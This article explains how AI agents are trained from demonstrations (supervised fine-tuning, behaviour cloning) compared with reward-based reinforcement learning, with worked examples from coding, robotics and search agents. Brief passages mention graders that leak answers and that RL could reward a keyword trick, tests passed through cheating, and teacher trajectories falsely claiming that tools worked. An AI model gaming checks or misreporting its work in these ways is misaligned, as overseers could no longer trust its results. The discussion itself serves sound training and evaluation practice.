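# Training AI agents on examples: supervised learning from demonstrations and how it differs from learning from rewards

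## What it means to train an agent on examples

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes its situation and acts, with each action affecting what it observes next. A coding assistant that runs commands in a software project is an agent, and so is a robot arm that uses camera images to choose each movement. One way to train an agent is supervised learning from demonstrations. Developers record a competent person or model doing the task, split the recording into inputs and correct outputs, and adjust a neural network until it reproduces those outputs. The main alternative is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the system tries its own actions and training adjusts it according to a reward. Developers train many current agents both ways.

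### One bug fix as training data

*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) includes the record of one coding run. The task was to fix a reported bug in yamllint, a program that checks YAML files. A user had given it a list of files to skip, but it checked them anyway. The agent could search and edit the program's code and run commands. A weaker model took the first 29 turns and spent most of them paging through the same three files without finding the fault. The experimenters then handed the run, with its history, to a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which found the fault, wrote and tested a fix, and solved the task.

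Claude's turns are the training examples. Three consecutive ones look like this:

| What the model has in front of it | What it does next |
|---|---|
| The bug report and every command so far with its output, ending with the last lines of `config.py` | Writes that the code accepts only a string in two places, and creates a script to reproduce the error |
| All of that, plus the new script and the message that the file now exists | Runs the script |
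| All of that, plus the error "ignore should contain file patterns" | Writes that the code expects a string and receives a list, and edits `config.py` |

In each row, the left column is the input and the right column is the output the network should learn to produce. The weaker model's 29 turns stay in the inputs because they were in Claude's context when it acted, but the experimenters do not train the network to copy them. Lauffer and colleagues trained the larger of their two models on 4,961 trajectories, each of which yields many input-output pairs.

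### States, actions and policies

The input in each pair is a *state*: everything the agent has to go on when it chooses an action. For a language-model agent this is normally the whole interaction so far. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, write it as

sₜ = (x, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

where x is the task description, each a is an action and each o is what the environment returned. The coding agent mini-SWE-agent follows this to the letter: every step adds to one list of messages, and the model receives that list. Other designs are possible. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained the language model GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web, and gave it a fresh written summary of its situation at every step. Whatever the summary left out, the model had no way to recall, so the summary was the state.

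An *action* is what the agent does in one turn. For a coding agent, this is usually some reasoning and a command, and for a robot it is a movement. The *policy* is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state, written π(a | s). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates how simple a policy can be with a thermostat that turns the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. In the agents discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and training changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output.

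A *reward* is a number that scores what the agent did. Lambert's thermostat gets a reward of +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. Li and colleagues' coding agent gets a single reward when it finishes, 1 if it solved the task and 0 if it did not. Learning from demonstrations does not require a reward, although developers often use one to decide which demonstrations to keep.

A *rollout* is one attempt at a task in which a policy acts and the environment responds, and the *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in that attempt. A trajectory is a *demonstration* when a *teacher* produced it and developers use it as training data. The policy that learns from it is the *learner*. Most papers call the teacher the "expert" and the learner the "student". The teacher can be a person. For example, Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 demonstrations from people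 who answered questions using the same text-based browser as the learner, through a friendlier interface. For language-model agents, the teacher is now more often another model. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as a strong teacher acting and a learner imitating it.

Training on examples usually starts with a model that has already been through *pretraining*, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The model learns a great deal this way, but it tends to continue a text rather than respond helpfully to it. In Lambert's example, a pretrained model receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, and when the data consist of inputs with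 correct outputs it is called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). After SFT, the model answers "Paris". Agents also need SFT to learn what a valid command looks like. Nakano and colleagues point out that without this step, a pretrained model could not have used their browser at all.

### Log loss

To adjust the network, developers need a number that measures how badly it reproduces the teacher's action. The standard choice is *log loss*, also called cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to that action. If the network gives the teacher's action a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22. If it gives the action a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30. The loss is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to lower the average loss across the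 examples.

A language model's action consists of many tokens, and the model assigns each one a probability given the tokens before it. The probability of the whole action is the product of these probabilities, so its log loss is the sum of the token losses. For example, if the model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 to the three tokens of a command, the token losses are 0.11, 0.22 and 0.05, and the loss for the whole command is 0.38.

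The log loss depends only on the probability the learner gives to the teacher's action. If the learner gives the teacher's command a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22, whether the remaining 0.2 goes to a harmless variant of that command or to a command that deletes the repository. Log loss measures agreement with the teacher as a proxy for success at the task, but a learner can do well on one and badly on the other.

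A related quantity, *KL divergence*, measures how far one whole probability distribution is from another. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities over outcomes drawn from the first. The order of the distributions matters. If a teacher chooses evenly between two commands while the learner gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51 from teacher to learner and 0.37 from learner to teacher.

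The first of those figures is part of the learner's average log loss, which is 1.20 in the same example. Of this, 0.69 comes from variation in the teacher's choices, which training cannot remove. The other 0.51 is the KL divergence from teacher to learner. Lowering the average log loss therefore moves the learner's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the learner also reproduces the teacher's inconsistencies.

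### An agent's outputs change its next inputs

So far this is ordinary supervised learning, the same in outline as training a spam filter on labelled e-mail. It relies on the assumption that training examples and later inputs are drawn independently from the same source. This is roughly true for a spam filter, because misjudging one message doesn't change the next.

An agent breaks the assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution, because its actions affect which states it meets. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe the problem as a difference between two distributions of states. Training measures the loss on states that the teacher reached, but in use the agent meets states that its own policy leads to. The two distributions match only to the extent that the agent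 already behaves like the teacher. Such a mismatch is generally called *distribution shift*, though papers on imitation often call it "covariate shift". Data from states that the agent itself reached are *on-policy*, and data from states that someone else reached, such as recorded demonstrations, are *off-policy*.

In the yamllint run, for example, the history by turn 30 contained repeated readings of the same files and no diagnosis. Claude, working alone from the first turn, would probably not have produced a history like that, so a collection of Claude's own complete runs would contain few examples of how to recover from it. A learner trained only on those runs could reach that situation and have little to copy. Lauffer and colleagues note that a language-model agent can cause the shift in two ways. It can alter the environment, for instance by editing the wrong file, and it also writes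 its own reasoning and commands into the history that it reads at the next turn.

So a learner can predict the teacher's actions well on recorded demonstrations it has never seen and still do poorly at the task. Over a long task, small errors can also lead to further errors.

### Behaviour cloning and supervised fine-tuning

Robotics researchers call the supervised learning of a policy from recorded demonstrations *behaviour cloning*, and language-model researchers call it supervised fine-tuning (SFT). On agent trajectories, both terms refer to the same procedure, which takes the states the teacher encountered, treats the teacher's actions as the correct outputs, and minimises the loss. Nakano and colleagues wrote "behavior cloning (i.e., supervised fine-tuning)" in 2021, and *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) also treats the terms as synonyms. Li and colleagues' comparison of training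 methods puts the two in a single row, where the states and actions both come from the teacher and every example has the same weight.

Recent work on robots also shows that training an agent on demonstrations can be the same as ordinary language-model training. In *VLMs are Native Action Models*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, write a robot's movements as plain characters. Each movement is one line of text with four fields. In their example, the rotation field reads `+0.00,+0.00,+1.00,-45.00`, where the first three numbers give the axis and the fourth gives the angle in degrees. Another field gives a direction and a distance, here six centimetres. The other two give the gripper opening and whether the task is complete. Software converts the line into joint commands, the arm moves, and the model receives new images. To train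 on demonstrations, Yi and colleagues apply the ordinary language-model log loss to the characters of the demonstrated action. Li and colleagues use the same formula for shell commands and code edits. Without any robot demonstrations, the pretrained model could already grasp a cucumber in 93% of trials, but pretrained models generally failed at harder tasks such as hanging a cup on a peg, so the team fine-tuned on demonstrations for those.

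Many robot policies output their actions in another form. *VLA-0* (2025) describes one family that divides each continuous movement into bins, assigns each bin a token, and uses the same log loss. Others attach a separate module that outputs continuous numbers and needs a different loss. The states and correct actions still come from the same source.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) more cautiously calls SFT "closely related" to behaviour cloning. That caution makes sense for a chatbot that learns to give single answers, because no environment responds between its actions. For an agent, it is hard to see how SFT differs from behaviour cloning.

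### The place of SFT in current training

Behaviour cloning is much older than language models. In 1988 Dean Pomerleau described ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer a van by imitating a human driver. WebGPT applied the method to a language model with a browser. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's InstructGPT used SFT as the first of three training steps, the last of which was RL. Its SFT step used about 10,000 examples by Lambert's count, while the open recipe Tülu 3 used about a million in 2024. Since then, RL has accounted for a growing share of the computing power developers use after pretraining.

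Many pipelines now use SFT to prepare a model for RL. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of agents that search and write reports, calls this a "cold start" that gives the model enough basic skill for RL to build on. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model made from two specialists, one for agentic tasks and one for alignment. Each specialist gets a short SFT phase, which settles the format of replies and the syntax of tool calls, and then RL. On-policy distillation then combines the two by training the final model to match the specialists' probabilities on text the final model itself produced. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar process.

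The order of the training stages varies. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the recipe for a model that runs on a user's device, puts distillation straight after SFT and RL last. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reverses the usual order for three of its six sizes and applies SFT, mainly on trajectories from two other companies' models, to a model that has already been through RL. The examples can also teach more than format. The SFT data for *Motif 3* (2026) include complete agent trajectories, along with corrected actions for the kinds of decision where an earlier version of the model tended to fail.

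Some developers stop at SFT. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent on a teacher's trajectories with no RL stage of their own. The agent solved 54.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues that human annotators checked. Three researchers did the work with 32 GPUs, and they estimate the cost of beating earlier fully open agents at about $2,000.

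## How learning from examples differs from learning from rewards

SFT and RL both change the probabilities a network gives to actions. They differ in where those actions come from and in what determines whether a probability goes up or down.

### The two objectives

Lowering the average log loss is the same as raising the average log probability of the teacher's actions:

SFT: maximise the average of log π(a | s), over states and actions from the teacher's trajectories

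RL aims at the average reward of the learner's own attempts:

RL: maximise the average of R(τ), over trajectories τ that the learner produces

R(τ) is the reward for the whole trajectory. It often comes from something like a test suite, and nobody can calculate directly how a test result would change with each of the network's weights. *Policy-gradient* methods get around this. They run the learner, record what it did, and then change the weights in the direction that raises the average of

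A(s, a) · log π(a | s)

over the states and actions in those rollouts. A is the *advantage*, which measures how much better an attempt went than the learner's attempts usually go. During the update, training treats it as a fixed number.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, estimates the advantage by comparing several attempts at the same task. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation of the rewards, here 0.43, which gives +1.73 and −0.58. Every action in a successful attempt gets the weight +1.73, including any that were useless.

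### Three choices

SFT and policy-gradient methods both raise an average of w(s, a) · log π(a | s), where w is a weight. Li and colleagues use this shared form to sort training methods by whose states they train on, whose actions they use as targets, and what weight they give each action.

| Method | States come from | Target actions come from | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (behaviour cloning) | The teacher | The teacher | 1 |
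| RL (policy gradient) | The learner | The learner | The advantage |
| DAgger | A mixture of teacher and learner | The teacher | 1 |
| On-policy distillation | The learner | The learner | log π(a \| s) for the teacher minus log π(a \| s) for the learner |

In DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the learner takes some of the turns, and the teacher labels every state reached with the action it would take there. The learner then trains on these labels as in SFT, so only the choice of states differs. On-policy distillation is more like RL, but it replaces the reward with a weight equal to the natural log of the teacher's probability for a command divided by the learner's. If the learner gives a command a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.2, the weight is −1.10 and training makes the command less likely. If the learner gives it 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.2, the weight is +0.69 and training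 makes it more likely.

SFT can also use a reward to weight the demonstrations. Developers who keep only those that pass a test in effect give the others a weight of zero.

### One decision, worked both ways

Suppose a coding agent has found the yamllint fault, where the code expects a string but receives a list. It can reread the file, join the list into one string, or add a branch that accepts lists. The agent gives these actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

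The network computes a raw score called a *logit* for each action, and the action's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. Under log loss, the update to each logit is 1 for the teacher's action or 0 for any other, minus the action's current probability. Under expected reward, it is the action's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The results, up to a step size, are:

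| | Reread | Join | Branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| SFT, when the teacher adds the branch | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| Expected reward, when only the branch works | −0.06 | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| Expected reward, when both fixes work | −0.24 | +0.18 | +0.06 |

When only the branch works, the SFT and RL updates point in the same direction, but the RL update is a tenth of the size because the learner tries the branch only once in ten attempts. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) and *GFT* (2026) show that, in general, SFT is equivalent to a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for matching the teacher exactly, divided by the learner's probability for that action. Here that probability is 0.1, so the division makes the SFT update ten times as large as the RL update. If the probability were 0.001, SFT would still raise the branch's logit by 0.999, while the expected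 RL update would raise it by about 0.001.

The equivalence applies only to the choice of action within a given state. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out that the states still come from the teacher's data, so rewriting the formula does not reduce distribution shift.

When both fixes work, the SFT update stays the same because the label still shows only the branch. It therefore lowers the probability of joining the list, even though that fix also works. The reward update raises the probability of both fixes, and raises that of the join more because the learner already tries it more often. With a step size of 1, SFT still raises the total probability of a working fix from 0.40 to 0.59, while the reward update raises it to 0.50. But if training continues on that one label, the probability of the join will eventually fall toward zero. If the demonstrations showed each fix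 half the time, the average SFT update would be (−0.6, +0.2, +0.4), which raises the probability of both fixes.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this situation in a small experiment. They trained a network to respond to an image of a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so 2 and 8 were both correct answers to an image of an 8. The SFT labels followed one arbitrary choice among the correct answers, while RL rewarded all of them. At the same accuracy, SFT moved the network further from its starting point and caused more forgetting of an earlier task. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) proves that when questions have several right answers and each demonstration shows one, a learner can in some cases fit the demonstrations as well as possible and still fail on new questions.

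The log loss itself does not cause this. Suppose developers sample actions from the learner and apply SFT only to the ones that work. In the example, these actions contain three joins for every branch, and the average update is (−0.6, +0.45, +0.15), which points in the same direction as the reward update. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that one difference remains. The plain policy gradient raises the average probability of success, while SFT on the learner's own successes raises roughly the average logarithm of that probability. On a logarithmic scale, going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 50% to 100%, so SFT on successes gives more weight to tasks the learner usually fails.

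### Dense and sparse feedback

A demonstration provides a target for every token, whereas a typical reward is one number for the whole attempt. According to *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, the information from a teacher, measured in bits, grows with the number of tokens, while the information from an outcome reward does not.

Suppose a demonstration has 5,000 tokens and the learner's average loss is 0.3 nats per token. The total loss is 1,500 nats, or about 2,160 bits, which is the information needed to tell the learner exactly what the teacher did. Eight attempts with a pass-or-fail reward supply at most eight bits in total, and only about 0.6 bits on average if the learner succeeds 1% of the time.

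Much of a demonstration is irrelevant to the task, such as the teacher's phrasing and variable names. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, argue that SFT cannot separate these details from what matters, while the few bits of information in a reward all concern success. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on school maths problems, adjusting only 13 numbers. RL raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%, and SFT raised it to 83%. With 120 numbers, RL reached 95% and SFT 84%. These results fit their explanation, but pretraining may have included similar problems, in which case RL needed only to bring out a skill the model already had.

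Sparse rewards cause problems on long tasks. *T1* (2026), an agent that works in a command-line terminal, found many tasks too hard to finish. Every failed attempt scored zero, even when it had met some of the requirements, so the developers switched to a reward based on how many individual checks an attempt passed. A model trained with GRPO also learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail or all succeed, because every advantage is zero. For this reason, Li and colleagues trained their GRPO model on 293 tasks of moderate difficulty.

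On-policy distillation gives dense feedback on the learner's own attempts. In one of Thinking Machines' examples, a learner answered a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher's probabilities penalised the tokens where the mistaken reasoning began, but not the wrong final answer, because it followed predictably from that reasoning. An outcome reward would have marked the answer wrong without locating the mistake.

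### Exploration and negative examples

RL can reinforce only what the learner tries. Suppose a task needs ten correct decisions in a row and the learner gets each one right half the time. On average, only one attempt in 1,024 succeeds, so a group of eight attempts will almost always all fail, whereas a single demonstration shows the learner all ten correct decisions.

Thinking Machines says RL uses most of its computing power on search. The company trained a model with RL for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a copy of the original model. With on-policy distillation, the copy reached the same level in fewer than ten steps, so learning the strategy from a teacher took far less training than finding it through RL. The search can still be worth the computing power because it can find strategies that no available teacher has demonstrated.

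RL also learns from mistakes, which plain SFT doesn't train on. SFT lowers the probability of a bad action only by raising the probabilities of demonstrated actions, since the probabilities must add up to 1. In RL, a failed attempt gets a negative weight. For example, if both fixes work but the learner rereads the file, its reward is 0 against an average of 0.4, so the weight is −0.4 and the update is (−0.16, +0.12, +0.04).

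The lost probability goes to the alternatives in proportion to how likely they already were. *e3* (2025) shows that penalising a likely wrong answer makes the learner's choices more varied, which helps it find rare correct ones. Jiang and colleagues report in their survey that training only by penalising wrong answers often matches or beats standard RL. But a penalty doesn't show which alternative is right. If only the branch worked, penalising the reread would raise the probability of the useless join three times as much as that of the branch, and the learner would have to try the join and fail before training corrected this.

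### Forward and reverse KL

SFT lowers the KL divergence from teacher to learner, called the *forward* KL, while on-policy distillation lowers the divergence from learner to teacher, called the *reverse* KL. Both are zero when the learner matches the teacher exactly. Often the learner can't match the teacher because the network is too small or there is too little data, and then the choice of divergence affects which imperfect copy training produces.

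Suppose a teacher uses each of two good commands 49.5% of the time and a harmful one 1% of the time. One possible learner uses one good command 98% of the time and each of the other two commands 1% of the time. Another uses all three equally often, so it picks the harmful command a third of the time. Minimising the forward KL favours the second learner (0.36, compared with 1.59 for the first), while minimising the reverse KL favours the first (0.63, compared with 0.91 for the second).

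Forward and reverse KL differ in whose actions they average over. Forward KL averages over the teacher's actions, and *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves that it grows without limit as the learner's probability for any part of the teacher's behaviour approaches zero. The learner therefore has to give some probability to everything the teacher does, even if it also gives some to actions the teacher avoids. Researchers call this "mode covering". Reverse KL averages over the learner's actions and penalises those the teacher would rarely take, so the learner can do well by copying only one part of the teacher's behaviour, known as "mode seeking". *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) recommends reverse KL when developers want to copy some aspects of the demonstrations perfectly and discard others, though the learner has to generate new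 answers.

Reverse KL works poorly when the learner starts with no knowledge of what it should copy. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an experiment that changed only the direction of the divergence. On questions about news the model had not seen, it scored 38% after training with forward KL and 11% with reverse KL. On tool use, which the model could already partly do, the scores were 66% and 56%. *UOPD* (2026), a method for training agents over many turns, applies reverse KL to actions the learner already takes and SFT (forward KL) to corrections from the teacher that the learner would rarely produce.

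RL is also related to reverse KL. Developers often add a penalty to the reward for moving away from the starting model, equal to the reverse KL from that model times a constant β. Under the ideal policy for this objective, each action's probability is its starting probability times e raised to its reward divided by β, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the coding example, with both fixes working and β set to 0.5, the probabilities become 0.17, 0.62 and 0.21. The two fixes keep their original ratio of three to one, so this kind of RL largely preserves the learner's preferences among correct actions.

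### When a copy can beat its teachers

When the demonstrations come from several teachers, SFT teaches the learner the average of their behaviour. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove that a learner sampling from this average cannot earn more reward than the best teacher if each teacher is equally likely to label any input.

The learner can outperform its teachers if it usually picks its most likely action. Developers control this with a setting called the *temperature*. Lowering it towards zero makes the learner choose its most likely actions more often, which in effect takes a vote among its teachers. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on online chess games between players rated up to 1000, and another on games between players rated up to 1300. At low temperature, both models played at around 1500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass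 those players, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in the data.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used simulated teachers who wrote about invented facts. Each teacher had only 20% of the facts right, yet a model trained on 100 of them answered more than 80% of questions correctly. About 20 teachers gave the correct answer to each question, while the other 80 were scattered over many different errors. When sampled at ordinary temperature, the model was only about as accurate as a single teacher.

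The vote fails if the teachers share a misconception. Abreu and colleagues describe two other ways a model trained to imitate its teachers can outperform them. It can learn from specialists who write mostly about what they know, or it can combine facts when no single teacher knows all of them.

Agent developers often use a single model as the teacher, which limits these gains. If the teacher chooses the right action 70% of the time and otherwise makes random mistakes, a learner that always picks the most likely action will avoid those mistakes. But if the teacher always makes the same mistake in a certain situation, the learner will copy it.

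### Choosing a method

The choice depends first on what developers have available.

| Method | Teacher | Checkable outcome | Safe place to try and fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Recorded trajectories are enough | Optional, for filtering | Not needed for training on recordings |
| RL | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| DAgger | Must give actions in states the learner reaches | Optional | Needed |
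| On-policy distillation | Must give probabilities for the learner's tokens | Optional | Needed |

The requirement in the teacher column can rule out on-policy distillation, since a human teacher cannot supply token probabilities and many companies do not release those of their commercial models. The last column matters most outside software. A coding agent can safely wreck a disposable copy of a project, but a robot arm may break something, and an agent with access to real customer accounts may do irreversible harm.

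RL usually needs many more attempts than SFT. Li and colleagues' SFT data came from one teacher attempt at each of 2,338 coding tasks, and 684 of those attempts passed the tests. In their GRPO run, the model made eight attempts at each of 293 tasks in each of three passes, or about 7,000 attempts in all.

Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on diagnosing faults in AI training jobs, using a 3-billion-parameter model and $8.69 of computing. The model scored 0.309 out of 1 before training, 0.325 after RL alone, 0.828 after SFT on 1,200 correct answers, and 0.830 after SFT followed by RL. The RL algorithm, GRPO, learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same problem. After SFT it had few differences to learn from, because the model's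 remaining mistakes were mostly the same on every attempt.

That strongly supports buying demonstrations first when they are cheap and correct, but the conditions favoured SFT. The RL runs lasted only 60 steps, and the demonstrations were perfect. Each task also required only a single answer, so early errors could not lead the model into unfamiliar states.

Learning from examples can also take a lot of compute. Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 400,000 maths solutions from a stronger model, and it scored 60% on a competition exam. They estimated that reaching 70% would take about two million solutions and about as much compute as RL. They also cite results from the Qwen3 team, who used 17,920 GPU hours of RL to raise a model's score on the same exam from 55% to 68%. On-policy distillation reached 74% with 1,800 GPU hours, not counting the compute used to train the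 teacher.

SFT therefore suits tasks where the learner almost never succeeds on its own, where mistakes have serious consequences, or where demonstrating the right action is easier than writing a test for it. RL suits tasks with a reliable test, attempts that use few resources, and many acceptable solutions, as long as the learner already succeeds some of the time. RL is also better when the aim is to outperform the available teachers. If a teacher can respond to the learner's own attempts, DAgger and on-policy distillation avoid much of the distribution shift in SFT without relying on a sparse reward.

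Examples and rewards can both be wrong in ways that don't show up in the training score. An early version of Sagtani and Garg's test leaked answers through information attached to the questions, and a simple keyword rule got a perfect score. RL on that version could have rewarded the same trick. After they fixed the leak, the rule scored 0.296. Running a crude strategy like this against the grader is an easy check before starting RL.

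A learner trained on demonstrations may copy an action without the reason for it. *Learning from an Imitable Teacher* (2026) describes a robot teacher that paused for up to 13 to 25 steps to let things settle. The learner had a horizon of only eight steps, and it stalled when it copied the pauses. The developers corrected such failures by changing the teacher's behaviour rather than the learner's controls. It is worth checking demonstrations before training for actions whose reasons the learner cannot observe.

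## Collecting demonstrations: quality and coverage

SFT trains an agent to copy whatever the teacher did in the recorded states, including its mistakes, and provides no target for states the teacher never reached. So before training, developers choose a teacher, record all the information it acted on, remove bad recordings, and balance the rest to cover the situations the agent will meet.

### Choosing the teacher

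Only human experts can demonstrate tasks that no model can do yet. Experts can also notice when a result passes its test but would be useless in practice. However, they work slowly and rarely write down their reasoning. Human labour also limits the supply of tasks. Terminal-Bench, a test for command-line agents, needed 93 contributors to produce 229 tasks. In *CLI-Gym*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead had an agent deliberately break working software installations, and turned each breakage into a repair task. They produced 1,655 tasks this way, using 2.3 billion tokens.

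Robot demonstrations usually come from a person who either steers the robot remotely or does the task with a hand-held gripper fitted with a camera. Steering records only movements that the robot can make, while a gripper is cheaper and easier to carry into new buildings. The software that tracks the gripper's position can fail near plain surfaces, and *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports that about 90% of its gripper recordings were usable.

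People who steer robots also work at different speeds. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, studied policies that predict a fixed number of future movements at once. If two operators follow the same path at different speeds, the same camera image has two different correct outputs. They trained a small network to predict the usual speed from the images, and adjusted each demonstration towards it. The average score on four tasks rose from 0.46 to 0.53 out of 1, about as much as they gained from 2.5 times the pretraining data. They didn't adjust differences in path, since going round an object to the left or the right can be equally good. Too many different paths may still cause trouble, since *Geometric Entropy* (2026) found that variety in the shape of the movement helps up to a point and then hurts.

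A stronger model can produce demonstrations by attempting thousands of tasks and writing out its reasoning as it goes. For example, in *POSEIDON*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 97,659 tasks built from scientific code and kept 64,477 successful trajectories. But a model trained on such demonstrations inherits the stronger model's systematic errors, and may lack the knowledge or skill behind some of the stronger model's choices.

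Demonstrations can also come from the learner itself. In *rejection sampling*, the learner attempts each task many times and developers keep the attempts that pass a check. The learner can reproduce every step in these trajectories because it has already done so. But they cannot introduce a skill it lacks, and tasks it always fails yield no demonstrations. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, compared training on a model's own correct answers with training on a stronger model's, using school-level science and maths questions with images. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 48.5% after training on the stronger model's answers and 47.6% after training on its own. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 53.9% and 53.2%. The stronger model's answers gave only a small advantage on these questions, which need a single answer. The advantage could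 be larger on long tasks, because the learner would have fewer successes of its own to copy.

### Recording what the teacher acted on

For a language-model agent, developers need to save the full history behind each action, along with the teacher's reasoning. *SWE-Master* (2026), a coding agent, keeps the reasoning and tool calls of its two teacher models and the reward for each run. *Training the Orchestrator* also saves the state after each action and the results of an automatic check run before and after each action. This record lets developers apply a new filter later without running the teacher again.

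Cutting the history short can remove the evidence for a decision. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a *deep research* agent, which answers hard questions through many rounds of web search. On BrowseComp-ZH, a set of Chinese-language search problems, it answered 3.5% of the questions when its history was limited to 16,000 tokens and 30% when the limit was 128,000. They changed the limit only during testing, but the result shows how heavily such an agent relies on what it read much earlier. If developers cut the teacher's history to 16,000 tokens before training, the reasons for many of the teacher's actions would no longer be visible.

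For robots, it is worth saving both the position the operator commanded and the position the arm reached, because the two can differ on imprecise hardware. When they do, Shi and colleagues suggest training on the positions reached.

### Three meanings of quality

Developers often call a demonstration "high quality" without saying which of these they mean:

| Meaning | Usual check | What the check can miss |
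|---|---|---|
| The outcome was right | Run tests, or compare the answer with a reference | Cheating, lucky guesses and useless steps |
| Every step was sound | A person or model reads the whole trajectory | Errors the reader overlooks, and steps the learner cannot reproduce |
| The learner can reproduce the step | Sample the learner's own actions, or look at the probability it gives the teacher's | Steps that are easy to copy and wrong |

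A trajectory can meet one of these standards and fail the others. For example, a coding agent may correctly guess which function contains a bug and edit it. The tests pass, but the record shows an edit without any investigation, and the learner will copy the guessing. In another run, the teacher recalls the function's name from pretraining and goes straight to it. The step is sound, but a learner that has never seen the name can only guess. The robot teacher in the previous section had the same problem, because its pauses lasted longer than the learner could plan ahead.

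### OffSeeker's five filters

Zhou and colleagues first needed questions that would force an agent to search. A language model listed ordinary nouns, a search engine found web pages about them, and the model picked out obscure names from those pages. A search agent then gathered facts linking the names. DeepSeek-V3.1 turned the facts into questions with known answers, and a final pass removed clues that made a question too easy. This produced 66,000 questions.

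Commercial models then attempted questions on the live web, with tools for searching, reading pages, looking things up in Wikipedia and running code. Each trajectory went through five checks in order, and Zhou and colleagues discarded it at the first failure:

1. *Tool results.* They removed trajectories in which a tool returned nothing or an error, usually because of a network or server fault.
2. *Format.* Every reasoning passage and tool call had to use the required markers, and every call had to be valid.
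3. *Length.* A trajectory had to contain between 8,192 and 131,072 tokens. They regarded shorter ones as too easy to need research.
4. *Answer.* A language model compared the final answer with the reference, allowing for differences in wording.
5. *Overall quality.* A language model read the whole trajectory and looked for six faults: claims that a tool had worked when it had not, results that did not match the search, invented results, a plausible solution resting on wrong reasoning, failure to revise a mistaken belief, and errors of logic.

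About 33,000 trajectories remained, including a small number from other public datasets to preserve skills such as running code. Running the checks in this order saves money because simple software can do the first three, and a language model then has to read only the trajectories that pass them. The fourth check covers the outcome and the fifth the steps. None of the five checks tests whether the 8-billion-parameter learner can reproduce what the much larger teacher did.

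The first filter leaves only runs in which the web tools always worked, so an agent trained on them has no example of what to do when a tool fails, as web tools do in use. It would be better to keep some of the trajectories in which a tool failed and the teacher handled it well, for instance by trying another source and saying that the first one was unavailable.

After SFT on this data, the learner scored 24.2% on BrowseComp-ZH, compared with 19.7% for a version trained on only 2,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many trajectories each filter removed, so it is hard to tell which of the five filters matter most.

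### A compiler and a validator as the filter

The fourth and fifth filters depend on a language model's judgement. *Training the Orchestrator* describes a stricter test, possible because the task is formal planning. A user describes a problem in ordinary language, and language models translate it into PDDL, a formal language for stating objects, actions and goals. The translation usually needs repairs, and at each step an orchestrator chooses which of 21 repair programs to run. Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues trained a small model to make that choice by copying GPT-5-mini.

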